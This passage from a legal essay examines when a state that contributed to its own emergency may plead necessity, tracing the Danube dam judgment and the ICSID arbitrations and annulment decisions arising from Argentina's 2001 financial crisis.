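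Nagy suggests that the court could have reached a different conclusion if states had by 1997 accepted a duty to assess environmental impacts and a principle of precaution, under which a state may act before the scientific evidence is complete. Both have gained wider acceptance since. He may well be right about the peril, because judges who took precaution seriously would have demanded less certainty from Hungary. But I think a stronger law might have weakened the position of Hungary, his former client, on contribution, because a state's failure to assess a dam before building it is easy to identify when the law clearly requires an assessment. Hungary suspended the works in 1989 partly to carry out the kind of assessment that, by its own argument, the two states should have made before 1977.

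The court dealt with the change of regime more sympathetically. It acknowledged the profound changes in Hungary in 1989, and that the country might have found it unusually difficult to reconcile the different views held at the time. It still drew its inference against Hungary, which is orthodox, since Hungary remained the same legal person. The timing does not help Hungary much either, because the government that called the whole project a "mistake" came in only in spring 1990, after the acceleration, the suspension and the abandonment of Nagymaros.

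Herczegh gave a more political account of the acceleration. He wrote that certain Hungarian leaders wanted to be able to claim that the project had passed the point of no return, so as to deal with growing opposition, and that the political changes of that year stopped them. He evidently thought this excused Hungary, but in law it counts against the country. If the leaders sped up the works so that nobody could later stop them, they were deliberately trying to leave Hungary without a choice, which would be a very clear contribution to a situation of necessity. However, the attempt failed, so it did not bring about such a situation.

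### Czechoslovakia's share

Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia had helped to create the emergency by ignoring evident ecological dangers and insisting on continued work at Nagymaros. It added that a 1976 agreement had made Czechoslovakia responsible for environmental research, but that Czechoslovakia had begun to assess the effects only in September 1990. By the end of the case, Hungary presented these alleged breaches as contributing to the state of necessity and no longer seemed to offer them as a separate justification for stopping work. Slovakia denied that there had been any breach.

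In paragraph 58 the International Court of Justice declined to examine Hungary's argument because it had already rejected the plea of necessity. That was a reasonable ground, but it applied equally to Hungary's own contribution, which the court had chosen to discuss one paragraph earlier. The court could have used Hungary's argument to answer Rosenstock's 1980 question about the injured state's own contribution, but it left the question open.

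Czechoslovakia's carelessness could not have lifted the bar if Hungary had contributed too, but it could have mattered to whether Hungary had contributed at all. If Czechoslovakia was responsible for the research and did it badly, Hungary's ignorance looks much less like an omission of its own. If both states misjudged the river because they relied on the same studies, a court that holds the mistake against only one of them should at least explain why. The obvious explanation, that Hungary had broken the treaty and Czechoslovakia at that stage had not, cannot justify the difference, because every state that pleads necessity has broken an obligation and the plea is meant to excuse that breach.

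Bedjaoui was more willing to see the two sides' conduct as connected. He described "intersecting violations" that fed one another in "a tangle of causalities hard to unravel". He seems to have meant mainly the exchange of breaches that began with Hungary's suspension and ended with the diversion of the river. He still rejected every justification that Hungary offered. The court held that each state owed the other compensation because both had committed wrongs. Oda (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, voted against that part of the judgment, and Vereshchetin (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, objected to making Slovakia pay because he thought the diversion was a lawful countermeasure. None of these points concerned what Czechoslovakia had done, or failed to do, before 1989.

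Herczegh came closest to proposing a middle course. He would have accepted Hungary's plea in full at Nagymaros. At Dunakiliti, where the works were nearly complete and the ecological harm more distant, he thought the state of necessity "debatable". He believed the circumstances there did not entirely relieve Hungary of responsibility but did mitigate it somewhat, and that the court should have taken this into account. He was writing about the strength of the peril, but the same approach would have suited the question of contribution better than the one the court took. It would have allowed the judges to hold Hungary's poor planning against it, give some weight to Czechoslovakia's, and still recognise whatever real danger the river faced.

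## Argentina's 2001 crisis and the first rulings, 2005 to 2008

Argentina's financial collapse in 2001 had both domestic and foreign causes, and economists disagreed about how much each mattered. Many foreign investors sued over their losses, so tribunals repeatedly had to decide whether Argentina had contributed to its own emergency. In six prominent rulings on the crisis between 2005 and 2008, four tribunals held that it had and two held that it had not.

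### How the crisis came about

In 1991, after years of very high inflation, Argentina fixed the peso by law at one US dollar. The central bank had to hold reserves against the pesos it issued, so the government could no longer print money to cover its deficits. Inflation collapsed, and the economy grew by an average of about 6 per cent a year until 1998.

The fixed rate left Argentina with few ways to absorb a shock. When a country's goods become too expensive abroad, it can usually let its currency fall. Argentina had to wait for wages and prices to fall instead, which takes a long recession, especially where labour laws make pay and employment hard to change. From 1998 it badly needed that adjustment. Russia defaulted that August, and lenders pulled back from emerging markets. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued. The dollar was also rising, and the peso,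 which was fixed to it, rose too.

Argentina had kept borrowing in the good years, which left it less able to borrow its way through a recession. Public debt grew from about a third of annual output in the mid-1990s to more than half by 2001. Nearly all of it was in foreign currency, so a devaluation would have greatly increased the debt burden. The government raised taxes and cut spending during the slump, which reassured few lenders and probably deepened the recession.

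The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent to Argentina for most of the decade. *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (Takagi, Cohen and colleagues, 2004), a review by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, counts five successive lending arrangements. Argentina missed its deficit target every year from 1994, and the IMF kept the programmes going by granting waivers. It raised its commitment twice in 2001, to about $22 billion by September, then withheld the next payment in December. Argentina defaulted on its sovereign debt that month and soon afterwards gave up the fixed exchange rate (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office Announces Release of Report*, 2004). By 2002 the economy had shrunk by nearly a fifth from its 1998 level.

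Takagi and colleagues mainly blamed Argentine policymakers for not bringing their budgets into line with the fixed exchange rate early enough. They also faulted the IMF for supporting weak policies for too long. Economists still disagree about how much each cause mattered. Some think the deficits made the fixed rate untenable. Others say the deficits were modest by international standards and blame the fixed rate itself or the sudden loss of foreign lending after 1998.

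On the any-cause reading of the contribution bar, Argentina contributed to the crisis whichever of these accounts is right. It chose its exchange rate, budgets and labour laws. Russia's default and Brazil's devaluation came from outside, but they did so much damage because of those choices. The economists' dispute matters more under the substantial-contribution test, which requires some estimate of how large Argentina's share was, and under a fault test, which depends on whether a careful government in the 1990s would have chosen differently.

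### Why the utility investors sued

On 1 December 2001, with depositors emptying their accounts, the government limited withdrawals to 1,000 pesos a month. Strikes, looting and riots followed, and dozens of people died. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December, and several successors took office and left within days. On 6 January 2002 the government of Eduardo Duhalde brought into force an Emergency Law that officials had drafted in six days. The law ended the fixed exchange rate, converted the charges of privatised utilities from dollars into pesos at the old rate of one to one, and stopped the companies from raising those charges in line with prices in the United States.

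These last measures undid the terms on which foreigners had invested. In 1992 Argentina split its state gas company into two pipeline companies and eight distributors, and offered them to investors with 35-year licences. As the investors understood the licences, the companies would calculate their charges in dollars, convert them into pesos for billing, and adjust them every six months by the US producer price index. Before the crisis, a customer who owed $10 for gas transport paid 10 pesos. Under the Emergency Law the customer still paid 10 pesos, but the peso soon fell to about three to the dollar, so the company received little more than $3. Any debts it owed to foreign lenders remained in dollars.

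Investors from the United States sued Argentina under the two countries' 1991 investment treaty. They argued that Argentina had broken its duty to treat them fairly and equitably, and had breached the treaty's "umbrella clause", which obliges a state to keep the specific commitments it has made about an investment. Argentina denied any breach and pleaded necessity in the alternative. It also relied on Article XI, the treaty's emergency clause, which exempts measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for the protection of a state's "essential security interests".

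The dollar tariffs complicate the question of whether Argentina contributed to its own crisis. They were part of the same programme as the fixed exchange rate, and a government that promises utilities dollar prices has another reason not to devalue. An investor who blames the policies of the 1990s for the crisis is therefore partly blaming the policies that made its own investment attractive. This does not excuse Argentina for breaking the promise, but the investor is a less obvious victim of those policies than Hungary's treaty partner was of Hungary's change of mind.

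### Opposite answers in CMS and LG&E

CMS Gas Transmission, a Michigan company, owned just under 30 per cent of one of the two pipeline companies. Three arbitrators sitting under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, ordered Argentina to pay CMS $133.2 million (*Award*, 2005). Sixteen months later, another tribunal ruled on a claim by LG&E, a Kentucky energy group with shares in three gas distributors. It found that Argentina had broken the treaty but excused it for nearly seventeen months of the crisis.

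The two cases concerned the same Emergency Law, treaty and industry. Both tribunals heard the same expert witnesses on the treaty clause, Anne-Marie Slaughter for Argentina and José Alvarez for the investors. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals and had been a judge in the Danube case. The table gives each tribunal's answers, with the paragraph numbers of its ruling.

| Question | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
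|---|---|---|
| Was there a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest? | The crisis was severe, but not severe enough to excuse the breach (319–322) | Yes, it threatened the state's survival (257) |
| Were the measures the only way? | No, other policies were available (323–324) | Yes, the state had to respond with a general recovery package (257) |
| Did Argentina contribute? | Yes, substantially (328–329) | The investors had not proved it (256–257) |
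| Did the treaty clause protect Argentina? | No (353–374) | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 (226–229) |
| Who bears the loss during the emergency? | Argentina, even if its plea had succeeded (388–394) | The investors (264) |

The parties in CMS took extreme positions on how far Argentina had contributed to the crisis. Argentina said that the crisis came mostly from outside, and CMS said that most of its causes were domestic. The tribunal thought that "the roots extend both ways", as in most crises of this kind. It adopted the ILC's substantial-contribution test and held that Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis. It said that no single administration had caused the crisis, which had begun with the earlier crisis of the 1980s and with government policies of the 1990s that "reached a zenith in 2002 and thereafter".

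The arbitrators gave almost no other reasoning. They did not name a policy, cite a figure or refer to any of the economists they had heard. To calculate CMS's losses, they hired independent experts to help them understand the two sides' valuations. They apparently saw no need for similar help with the causes of the economic collapse, although that question was surely no easier.

The tribunal said that domestic and foreign causes are unavoidably mixed in a global economy. If so, every state in a financial crisis will have contributed something to it, and whether the bar applies depends on how much contribution is "sufficiently substantial". The tribunal gave no measure of this, saying only that Argentina's policies had contributed "significantly" and that the foreign causes did not exempt it. It is therefore unclear whether the bar would also apply to a government that had balanced its budgets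 but kept the fixed exchange rate.

The tribunal's dates are also odd. It went as far back as a policy of the 1980s but did not explain why it stopped there rather than earlier. The phrase "2002 and thereafter" raises a different problem, because the Emergency Law dates from January 2002. If the tribunal counted that law as a contribution to the crisis, it rejected Argentina's plea because of the same measures the plea was meant to excuse, and no plea could succeed on that approach. The tribunal may have meant only that the effects of older policies peaked in 2002, but it did not say so.

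The LG&E tribunal was just as brief but reached the opposite result. In paragraph 256 it accepted that a state that helped cause an emergency should not be able to plead necessity. It held that the investors "have not proved" that Argentina had done so, and added that the government had shown a desire to slow the crisis by all available means. In the next paragraph it found "no serious evidence in the record" that Argentina had contributed to the crisis.

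The two findings are not strictly contradictory, because each tribunal decides on the evidence before it, and that evidence may differ. But the LG&E tribunal could find a failure of proof only because it placed the burden on the investors. CMS had argued that Argentina needed to show it had not contributed to the crisis. The ILC's commentary generally supports CMS's position, because it expects a state to justify or excuse its own conduct.

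The LG&E approach still has some merit. It is close to impossible for a state to prove that it contributed nothing to a recession, and courts often require the party alleging misconduct to prove it. A sensible compromise would have required the investors to identify particular policies and Argentina to explain them, since the government had the records. But the tribunal did not explain its choice or acknowledge that it was departing from the usual rule. Its passage on contribution also did not mention the CMS award, which had found against Argentina on this point and had been public for more than a year.

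The decision itself contains some evidence that Argentina contributed to the emergency. The tribunal remarked that, judging by the record number of emergency decrees since 1901, Argentina had spent more time in declared emergencies than out of them. It used this to argue that emergencies should be exceptional, but such a history also reflects on how the country had governed itself. More awkwardly, the tribunal dated the start of the state of necessity to the day the government restricted bank withdrawals, and said that this decree had "triggered widespread social discontent". The riots that followed were among its main reasons for finding an emergency. Argentina could reply that the decree was a response to a run on the banks, since the central bank had lost $11 billion, or 40 per cent of its liquid reserves, in the last quarter of 2001. That may show that the decree was justified, but the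 decree could still have contributed to the disorder.

The government's wish to contain the crisis is also a weak ground, since the bar is mainly about how an emergency arose, and the later response does not change that. The tribunal may have been thinking of fault, because it said in the same paragraph that the exception disappears "if there is fault by the State". In that case, good conduct during the crisis could suggest that the government generally acted responsibly, but it would still be weak evidence about the budgets of the mid-1990s.

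Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asked in his title whether the split between the tribunals was unnecessary. Neither tribunal needed to decide whether Argentina had contributed to its own crisis. The CMS tribunal had already found that Argentina had other ways to respond, which was enough to defeat the plea of necessity under customary law. The LG&E tribunal excused Argentina under the treaty clause and said that its analysis of Article 25 would not have established the defence alone. Both findings on contribution were therefore unnecessary to the outcome, as was the one in paragraph 57 of the Danube judgment. This may partly explain why the arbitrators spent so little time on the question.

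The CMS arbitrators seemed uneasy with treating necessity as an all-or-nothing defence. They wrote that situations like this come "in many shades of grey", and that the crisis should affect compensation even though it did not excuse the breach. In 1980, some ILC members had wanted necessity to play a similar extenuating role. But the tribunal considered the severity of the crisis, not Argentina's share in causing it, so it gave no guidance on how to treat a state partly responsible for its own emergency.

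### Enron and Sempra

Two more gas investors won in 2007. Enron had invested in the other pipeline company, and Sempra, a Californian utility group, had invested in two distributors. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, each award was for more than $100 million. Annulment committees later set both awards aside. Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who had presided in CMS, presided in both cases, and the two awards' reasoning on contribution is almost word for word the same.

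The Enron and Sempra tribunals both started from the principle that a party may not profit from its own fault. They found that Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis, which could not be blamed entirely on outside causes. They said that the problem had built up over a decade and that, although no single administration had created it, the state had to answer for it as a whole (Enron award, paras. 311-312; Sempra award, paras. 353-354).

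Both tribunals justified the bar by appealing to fault, but they applied a test of causation alone and neither found any fault. Earlier in its award, the ICSID tribunal in Sempra had no reason to doubt that Argentina was "guided by the best of intentions". It also refused to call the emergency measures arbitrary, since the government believed they were the best response to the crisis. Those remarks concern 2002, so they do not clear the governments of the 1990s. But if fault is the reason for the bar, a tribunal should be able to name the faulty decision, whether that was the fixed exchange rate, the borrowing or the failure to change course after 1998.

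Treating the state as a single legal person explains why Duhalde's government had to answer for its predecessors' policies, just as Hungary's had to answer for a treaty signed under communism, but it does not explain which of those policies were wrong. Over ten years a state makes hundreds of economic decisions, some helpful and some harmful. A tribunal that looks only at their combined effect is asking whether the economy did badly, which is true in every case about a financial crisis.

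### The treaty clause and Article 25

Article XI mattered so much to these cases because it is shorter and less demanding than Article 25. It does not require that a measure be the only way to protect the interest, and it does not mention whether the state contributed to the emergency. If the grain exporter's treaty had contained such a clause, its government could have argued that the export ban was necessary for public order, regardless of what had happened to the reserves.

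Argentina also argued that the clause was self-judging, meaning that each state could decide for itself what was necessary and a tribunal could review only whether it had acted in good faith. The CMS and LG&E tribunals both rejected this. The CMS tribunal reasoned that states which want such a power say so expressly. The LG&E tribunal relied on evidence of how the two countries had understood the clause when they signed the treaty in 1991, a year before the United States began to treat such clauses as self-judging. Both tribunals also rejected the investors' argument that the clause covered only war and similar threats. The LG&E tribunal said that an attack on a state's economic foundation can be as serious as "any military invasion".

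The tribunals disagreed about how to decide whether a measure was "necessary". In paragraph 374 of its award, the ICSID tribunal in CMS said it had to examine whether the emergency met the conditions of customary law as well as those of the treaty. In effect, this applied all of Article 25 under the treaty clause, including the bar on states that had contributed to the emergency. A state that failed the customary test would also fail the treaty test, so it is hard to see what the clause would add.

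Argentina applied for annulment, and a three-member committee that included Crawford ruled on 25 September 2007. ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* in CMS distinguished the treaty clause, Article XI, from Article 25 in paragraphs 129 to 135. The committee reasoned that if the treaty clause applies, the treaty's substantive duties do not apply to the measure, so the state has not broken them. Article 25 excuses a breach, so it is relevant only after a tribunal has found one. The committee also found that the conditions differ. For example, Article XI has no counterpart to Article 25's rule against seriously impairing another state's essential interest.

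This difference also affects compensation. The CMS tribunal had relied on Article 27 to say that Argentina would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded. The committee disagreed with respect to the treaty clause, because while the clause applied there would be no breach and so nothing to compensate. The LG&E tribunal had reached a similar result a year earlier, leaving the investors to bear their losses for the period of the emergency.

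The committee's criticism did little to help Argentina. An annulment committee may set aside an award only on a few grounds, such as a manifest excess of the tribunal's powers, and may not correct ordinary errors of law. The committee found that the tribunal had applied Article XI, although "cryptically and defectively". It annulled only the finding on the umbrella clause, and Argentina still owed CMS the full sum.

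The Sempra tribunal issued its award three days later and, like the Enron tribunal in May, applied the customary conditions to the treaty clause. Argentina's contribution to the crisis therefore counted against it under both the clause and customary law. By the committee's reasoning, this was a mistake, because a tribunal should interpret the clause on its own terms before turning to Article 25.

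The committee did not say what those terms imply for a state that caused its own emergency. One view is that the bar should not be read into the clause. The two states could have copied such a condition from draft Article 33, which had been public for eleven years when they signed the treaty, but they did not. A riot is also just as dangerous to the public when bad policy provoked it. The opposing view is that investors most need an investment treaty when a government is in trouble, often through its own mismanagement, as the investors in LG&E pointed out. A clause that applied whatever the cause of the trouble would remove their protection at that point, and perhaps create moral hazard.

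A position between these views is possible. Tribunals interpret treaties in good faith, and no sensible tribunal would let a government stir up disorder to escape its obligations. That would justify a narrow exception for deliberate or reckless conduct, but not carrying over a bar that may apply to any substantial contribution, however innocent. Argentina's critics accused it of bad budgeting and of keeping the fixed exchange rate too long, not of deliberately causing the crisis, so under this approach Argentina could probably still have relied on the clause.

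### National Grid and the "fertile ground" for a crisis

National Grid, a British company with a stake in Argentina's high-voltage electricity network, sued under the treaty between Argentina and the United Kingdom. That treaty has no equivalent of Article XI, so Argentina could rely only on customary necessity, which was fully subject to the contribution bar. The tribunal ruled against Argentina in November 2008.

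The tribunal explained how Argentina had contributed to the crisis better than any before it. It found that the country's own policies had left it vulnerable to the outside shocks that set off the crisis in the late 1990s. According to *Tribunal rebuffs defense of necessity in recently published award*, a report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the tribunal pointed to foreign debt, fiscal policy and a rigid labour market. These internal factors were "under the control of the Respondent" and had "created fertile ground for the crisis to develop" when the shocks arrived.

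ILC members had reasoned similarly when they chose "contributed" over "caused" in 1980. The account also fits the economics reasonably well. Brazil's devaluation hurt Argentina badly because the peso could not fall with the Brazilian currency, and the loss of foreign lending hurt because the government needed to borrow so much.

Every economy is vulnerable to some degree. Dependence on tourism exposes a country to pandemics, and dependence on imported fuel exposes it to oil shocks. If vulnerability alone is enough to bar the plea, the standard is close to the any-cause reading. Asking whether the government had control narrows the standard a little, because a government cannot choose its climate or its neighbours. But it can control a policy without being careless in adopting it. Labour laws that slow the fall of wages in a slump also protect workers, and it would be strange to treat such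 a democratic choice as misconduct towards foreign shareholders.

The tribunal also needed to know how much Argentina's policies had mattered, which its image of fertile ground does not measure. One way to find out is to ask what would have happened to a similar country with less debt or a floating currency. Several of Argentina's neighbours went through recessions after 1998 without a collapse on the same scale, which suggests that policy made a large difference. But Uruguay had a severe banking crisis in 2002, partly because Argentine depositors withdrew their money. With such comparisons, the tribunal could at least have shown why it thought the contribution substantial. That is much harder to establish than its finding that outside factors were not solely responsible.

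The National Grid tribunal also held that a state's conduct during a crisis can count as a contribution. This must be right in principle, because a government can turn a manageable emergency into a disaster. If the grain exporter's officials had let the remaining stocks rot during the drought, they would have contributed to the famine as surely as those who sold the reserves. The holding also shows how much the tribunals disagreed, since in LG&E the government's efforts after the crisis began had helped it escape the bar.

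An important limit follows from the difficulty with "2002 and thereafter" in the CMS award. A tribunal may count separate acts that made the emergency worse, such as a botched restriction on bank withdrawals, but it cannot fairly count the treaty breach for which the state is pleading necessity. If Argentina needed to freeze the tariffs to contain the crisis, the freeze cannot also be the reason why it may not rely on the crisis.

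### Continental Casualty and the praise of outsiders

Two months before the National Grid ruling, another tribunal had decided almost entirely in Argentina's favour. Continental Casualty, an Illinois insurer, owned an Argentine insurance company that kept its money in bank deposits, treasury bills and government bonds. Continental Casualty claimed $112 million and won $2.8 million plus interest (Vis-Dunbar, 2008, *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic*).

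ICSID's *Award* (2008) followed the approach that the CMS annulment committee had recommended and began with the treaty clause. The tribunal's president, Giorgio Sacerdoti, was also a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and the tribunal borrowed its test of necessity from trade law. It asked whether a measure contributed materially to protecting the interest at stake and whether the government had a reasonably available alternative that would have complied with the treaty. The measure did not have to be the only possible response. The tribunal found that the limits on withdrawals, the conversion of dollar deposits and most of the debt measures met this test.

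Although the tribunal separated the clause from Article 25, it still considered Argentina's own role twice, and it did not reject the defence on that ground either time. As part of the test of necessity, it asked whether different policies earlier would have avoided the need for the emergency measures. Then, from paragraph 234, it asked directly whether Argentina had contributed to the situation.

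One advantage of asking about earlier policies under the heading of alternatives is that the investor must describe a policy, say when the government could have adopted it and show that it would have worked. Economists can test, at least roughly, a claim such as "Argentina should have left the fixed rate in 1997". That claim has obvious difficulties, since contracts throughout the economy were in dollars and leaving the fixed rate might simply have brought the crisis forward. The finding in CMS that policies since the 1980s had contributed significantly to the crisis was never tested in this way.

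On Argentina's contribution to the crisis, the tribunal stressed that the international financial community, including the IMF and the United States government, had supported and praised the country's economic policies until shortly before the collapse. It did not think that Argentina had forfeited the protection of the clause by following them. This reasoning is close to a fault test, because even if the policies helped to cause the collapse, as they may well have, it is hard to call a government careless for following widely accepted advice.

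This praise is imperfect evidence, though. Outsiders admired the fixed exchange rate, the privatisations and the fall in inflation, but they were less happy about the budgets. Argentina missed its deficit targets year after year, and it could not treat the IMF's continued lending as approval of the misses. The 2004 evaluation also found that the IMF had misjudged the programme, so its support shows only that the mistake was common among experts. That may be enough for a fault test, which depends on what a competent adviser would have said at the time. It is irrelevant to the substantial-contribution test, because a bad policy does the same damage whether or not the IMF supports it.

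The tribunal ruled against Argentina only on the restructuring of certain treasury bills in late 2004. The worst of the crisis was long over by then, and the government was offering holders only a fraction of what it owed them. The tribunal thought the measure was no longer necessary, and Argentina had to pay.

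## Annulments and later Argentine rulings, 2010 to 2017

In the summer of 2010, two ICSID committees annulled the Enron and Sempra awards, whose tribunals had reasoned about Argentina's contribution to its crisis in almost the same words. Only the Enron committee objected to that reasoning. It asked what "contributed" means in Article 25(2)(b), a question earlier tribunals had mostly not addressed, and identified several possible meanings without choosing one. Later tribunals adopted different meanings.

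### The possible readings of "contributed"

Argentina had complained that the Enron tribunal never identified how Argentina had contributed to the crisis or why its contribution was substantial. In ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), the three committee members first considered the condition that a state must not have contributed to the situation of necessity. They thought it "self-evident" that the wording could be interpreted in more than one way. The tribunal therefore had to choose an interpretation, explicitly or implicitly, before applying the condition to Argentina.

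On the most literal interpretation, a state cannot plead necessity if there is "any causal link at all" between its conduct and the emergency. According to the committee, this any-cause reading bars the plea even when the state's contribution was small and blameless and the state could not have foreseen the result.

The committee doubted that the Enron tribunal had meant this, because the tribunal had described the bar as a way to stop a party taking legal advantage of its own fault. But that left open how much fault the bar requires. The committee asked whether the state must have intended to bring about the emergency, whether recklessness or negligence is enough, or whether "some even lesser degree of fault" will do. For the grain exporter that sold its reserves before a drought, the readings work out roughly as follows:

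- **Any causal link:** it loses the plea because it sold the reserves, even if every forecaster had predicted good harvests.
- **Intention:** it loses the plea only if it sold the reserves in order to create a shortage and escape its contract.
- **Recklessness:** it loses the plea if it knew that a drought was likely and sold anyway.
- **Negligence:** it loses the plea if a careful government would have checked the forecasts and kept the grain.
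- **Lesser fault:** the committee gave no example, but a defensible sale that turned out to be poor judgement might count.

The committee's list omits the ILC's substantial-contribution test, which is a little odd because the Enron tribunal had called Argentina's contribution "substantial". The size of a contribution can vary independently of the blame for it. A reckless government, for example, may contribute very little to a crisis, so a tribunal that has decided how much fault the bar requires must still decide how large the contribution had to be.

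When the committee discussed the "only way" condition, it asked whether a tribunal should judge the alternatives by what it knows when it writes the award or by the information the government reasonably had at the time. It largely did not raise the same question about contribution, where hindsight matters at least as much, because Argentina's fixed exchange rate looked far better in 1996 than in 2002.

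### An economist's answer to a legal question

The Enron investors had relied on a report by the economist Sebastián Edwards. He thought outside factors had played a "minor" part in Argentina's slowdown after 1998 compared with its own "misguided policies", which had greatly amplified the shocks from abroad. The committee concluded that the tribunal had gone straight from this opinion to its finding that Argentina had contributed to the situation of necessity.

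The ICSID committee said the tribunal should first have found the facts, using Edwards's report along with the other evidence. Second, it should have worked out the legal elements of Article 25(2)(b) and applied them to those facts. Only then could it conclude whether Argentina had contributed in the legal sense. Because the tribunal skipped the second step, in the committee's view it had applied an economist's opinion instead of the law.

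The second step matters because an economist who calls a policy "misguided" may mean that it turned out badly, or that a competent government would have known better when adopting it. The first meaning supports a finding of cause, while the second comes closer to a finding of negligence. Neither would establish that Argentina intended the crisis. The arbitrators need to decide which test they are applying before they can know what to ask the witness.

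Still, the committee was rather hard on the tribunal. It accepted that neither side seemed to have argued about the legal definition of "contributed". The tribunal had also linked the bar to fault and called the contribution substantial. This reasoning addressed the second step only thinly, but that is arguably a poor application of the law rather than a failure to apply it. The committee had refused to disturb other parts of the award merely because the tribunal's interpretation might be wrong.

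The seriousness of the gap also depends on which test applies. If the tribunal believed Edwards, his evidence would have answered most of the question under the substantial-contribution test, because how much of a recession comes from domestic policy is largely a question for economists. The tribunal needed to know much more under a fault test, including what Argentina's ministers could have foreseen.

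### What the Enron annulment decided

Whether Argentina had contributed to its crisis mattered to the outcome before the Enron committee, unlike in the Danube case before the ICJ. One sound finding against Argentina under Article 25 would have sustained the tribunal's rejection of the customary necessity plea. But the committee had already found that the tribunal mishandled the "only way" condition, so whether the rejection stood depended partly on the contribution finding.

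The committee annulled the finding that Argentina could not plead necessity. It also annulled the order to pay $106.2 million and the findings that Argentina had breached the treaty, because the tribunal might have found no liability had it accepted the plea. The unrelated parts of the award, such as those on jurisdiction, remained in force.

But the committee did not hold that Argentina's plea was valid. It had no power to replace the tribunal's findings with its own, and said that only a new tribunal could decide the question if either side resubmitted the dispute. Argentina thus escaped the award without anyone ruling that it had not contributed to the crisis. Lawyers can cite the decision to show that a tribunal must choose a meaning for "contributed", but not to support any particular meaning.

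### Why Sempra fell on a different ground

A month earlier, another committee had annulled the whole Sempra award for a reason unrelated to contribution. In ICSID's *Decision on the Argentine Republic's Application for Annulment of the Award* (2010), the committee held that the tribunal had never applied Article XI, the treaty emergency clause. The tribunal had reasoned that it did not need to examine the clause separately because the crisis did not meet the conditions of Article 25.

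The committee relied on the CMS annulment committee's distinction between a rule that excuses a breach and a clause under which there is no breach. It added that two states may agree on their own terms for emergencies, since states may depart from the customary rule on necessity. It concluded that Article 25 "does not offer a guide to interpretation" of the clause, even though a few words in the two texts are similar.

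The Sempra and Enron committees reached matching results but disagreed about both customary necessity and the treaty clause, Article XI. The Sempra committee remarked that the tribunal had given "a detailed account of its reasoning" on customary necessity, while the Enron committee called a nearly identical passage on contribution "cursory". The Enron committee saw no annullable error in treating Article XI as equivalent to Article 25, the mistake for which the Sempra committee had annulled the award before it. It annulled the Enron tribunal's finding on Article XI only because that finding depended on the defective one about Article 25.

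Two committees annulled very similar awards within weeks of each other, each for an error the other had not found, so neither decision is a strong authority on the law of necessity. The Enron committee's list of readings is useful mainly because it describes a real ambiguity that later tribunals had to deal with, whether or not they agreed with the annulment.

### El Paso puts the bar into the treaty clause

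El Paso, an American energy company, had owned minority stakes in Argentine oil, gas and electricity businesses. In October 2011 a tribunal awarded it $43.03 million. The arbitrators started with Article XI, as the CMS and Sempra committees thought a tribunal should, but they then interpreted it to mean that a state cannot rely on the article if it contributed to the emergency.

The tribunal reasoned that a measure is not "necessary" under the clause if the state contributed, "by acts or omissions", to the situation that called for it. *Separate Opinion of Professor Antonio Remiro Brotons, Arbitrator* sets out the two arguments behind this. The first was that the treaty was meant to give investors some stability, so a state that had substantially contributed to an emergency could not use that emergency to escape its promises. The second came from Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention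 on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to take account of other relevant rules of international law that bind the parties. The tribunal thought Article 25(2)(b) reflected such a rule.

The tribunal then found, by a majority, that Argentina had failed to control its budget deficit, the growth of its debt and its rigid labour market. It found that these failures had contributed substantially to the crisis and left the country less able to respond to shocks from abroad. The National Grid tribunal had identified much the same failures in 2008. Both tribunals applied a version of the substantial-contribution test and counted the government's failures to act as contributions.

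"Failed to control" is a very broad description. It covers a government that loses control of its deficit through carelessness or because a recession has cut its tax revenue.

The order of the tribunal's questions also mattered, because by asking first about Argentina's contribution to the crisis, it never had to decide whether the measures were necessary to protect public order. It had described the emergency measures as reasonable and not arbitrary, and thought the later recovery might partly confirm that the policy was adequate. Under the words of Article XI alone, those views would have helped Argentina.

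Argentina applied for annulment and lost. One of its complaints was that the tribunal had stated no legal standard for contribution and had relied on economic arguments, which was very like the objection that had succeeded in Enron. Argentina also said that the bar does not appear in Article XI. In ICSID's *Decision of the ad hoc Committee on the Application for Annulment* (2014), the committee answered the second point by noting that the tribunal had explained its interpretation over twelve paragraphs. The tribunal had drawn on the Vienna Convention, the treaty's purpose, earlier awards and the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for commercial contracts. The committee considered that reviewing how a tribunal had interpreted the law would turn it into a court of appeal.

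The annulment of the Sempra award settled little about Article XI. The Sempra and El Paso tribunals both used the customary bar to reject Argentina's defence under that clause. The Sempra tribunal treated the clause as if it added nothing to Article 25, and its award was annulled. The El Paso tribunal presented the bar as part of the meaning of "necessary", and its award stood.

Argentina again sought annulment in a case brought by the water companies Suez and Vivendi, where the tribunal had rejected its necessity plea on the same day that the Enron committee issued its decision. In ICSID's *Decision on Argentina's Application for Annulment* (2017), the committee considered objections that the tribunal had not established the legal standards for necessity and had ignored relevant evidence. The committee left the award in place, so an argument that had succeeded in 2010 failed in 2014 and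 again in 2017.

### Remiro Brotóns's objection

A later tribunal followed El Paso almost word for word in a claim by American gas producers. Antonio Remiro Brotóns, one of its arbitrators, agreed that Argentina was liable but wrote separately to reject the reasoning. He does not name the case in his opinion, but it appears to be Mobil Exploration's claim, in which the tribunal ruled on liability in 2013.

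His main objection was that interpreting a phrase is different from adding a condition to it. Article 31(3)(c) helps a tribunal read a treaty consistently with the rest of international law, but in his view it does not allow the tribunal to add a requirement that the two governments left out. He saw no evidence that Argentina and the United States had given "necessary" the special meaning it has in the customary rule. He also thought that reading the customary conditions into the clause would deprive it of any useful effect.

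This seems right. If the rule on contribution is relevant to the meaning of "necessary", the rule that a measure must be the "only way" is surely relevant too. A tribunal that applied both would return to the position that led to the annulment of the Sempra award. The El Paso tribunal avoided this difficulty only because it did not need to go beyond contribution.

Remiro Brotóns also thought the argument from the treaty's purpose was one-sided, because the treaty was meant to promote the economic development of both countries as well as to protect investors. That is a fair reply, but investors still need some protection from a government that manufactures an emergency or takes advantage of one.

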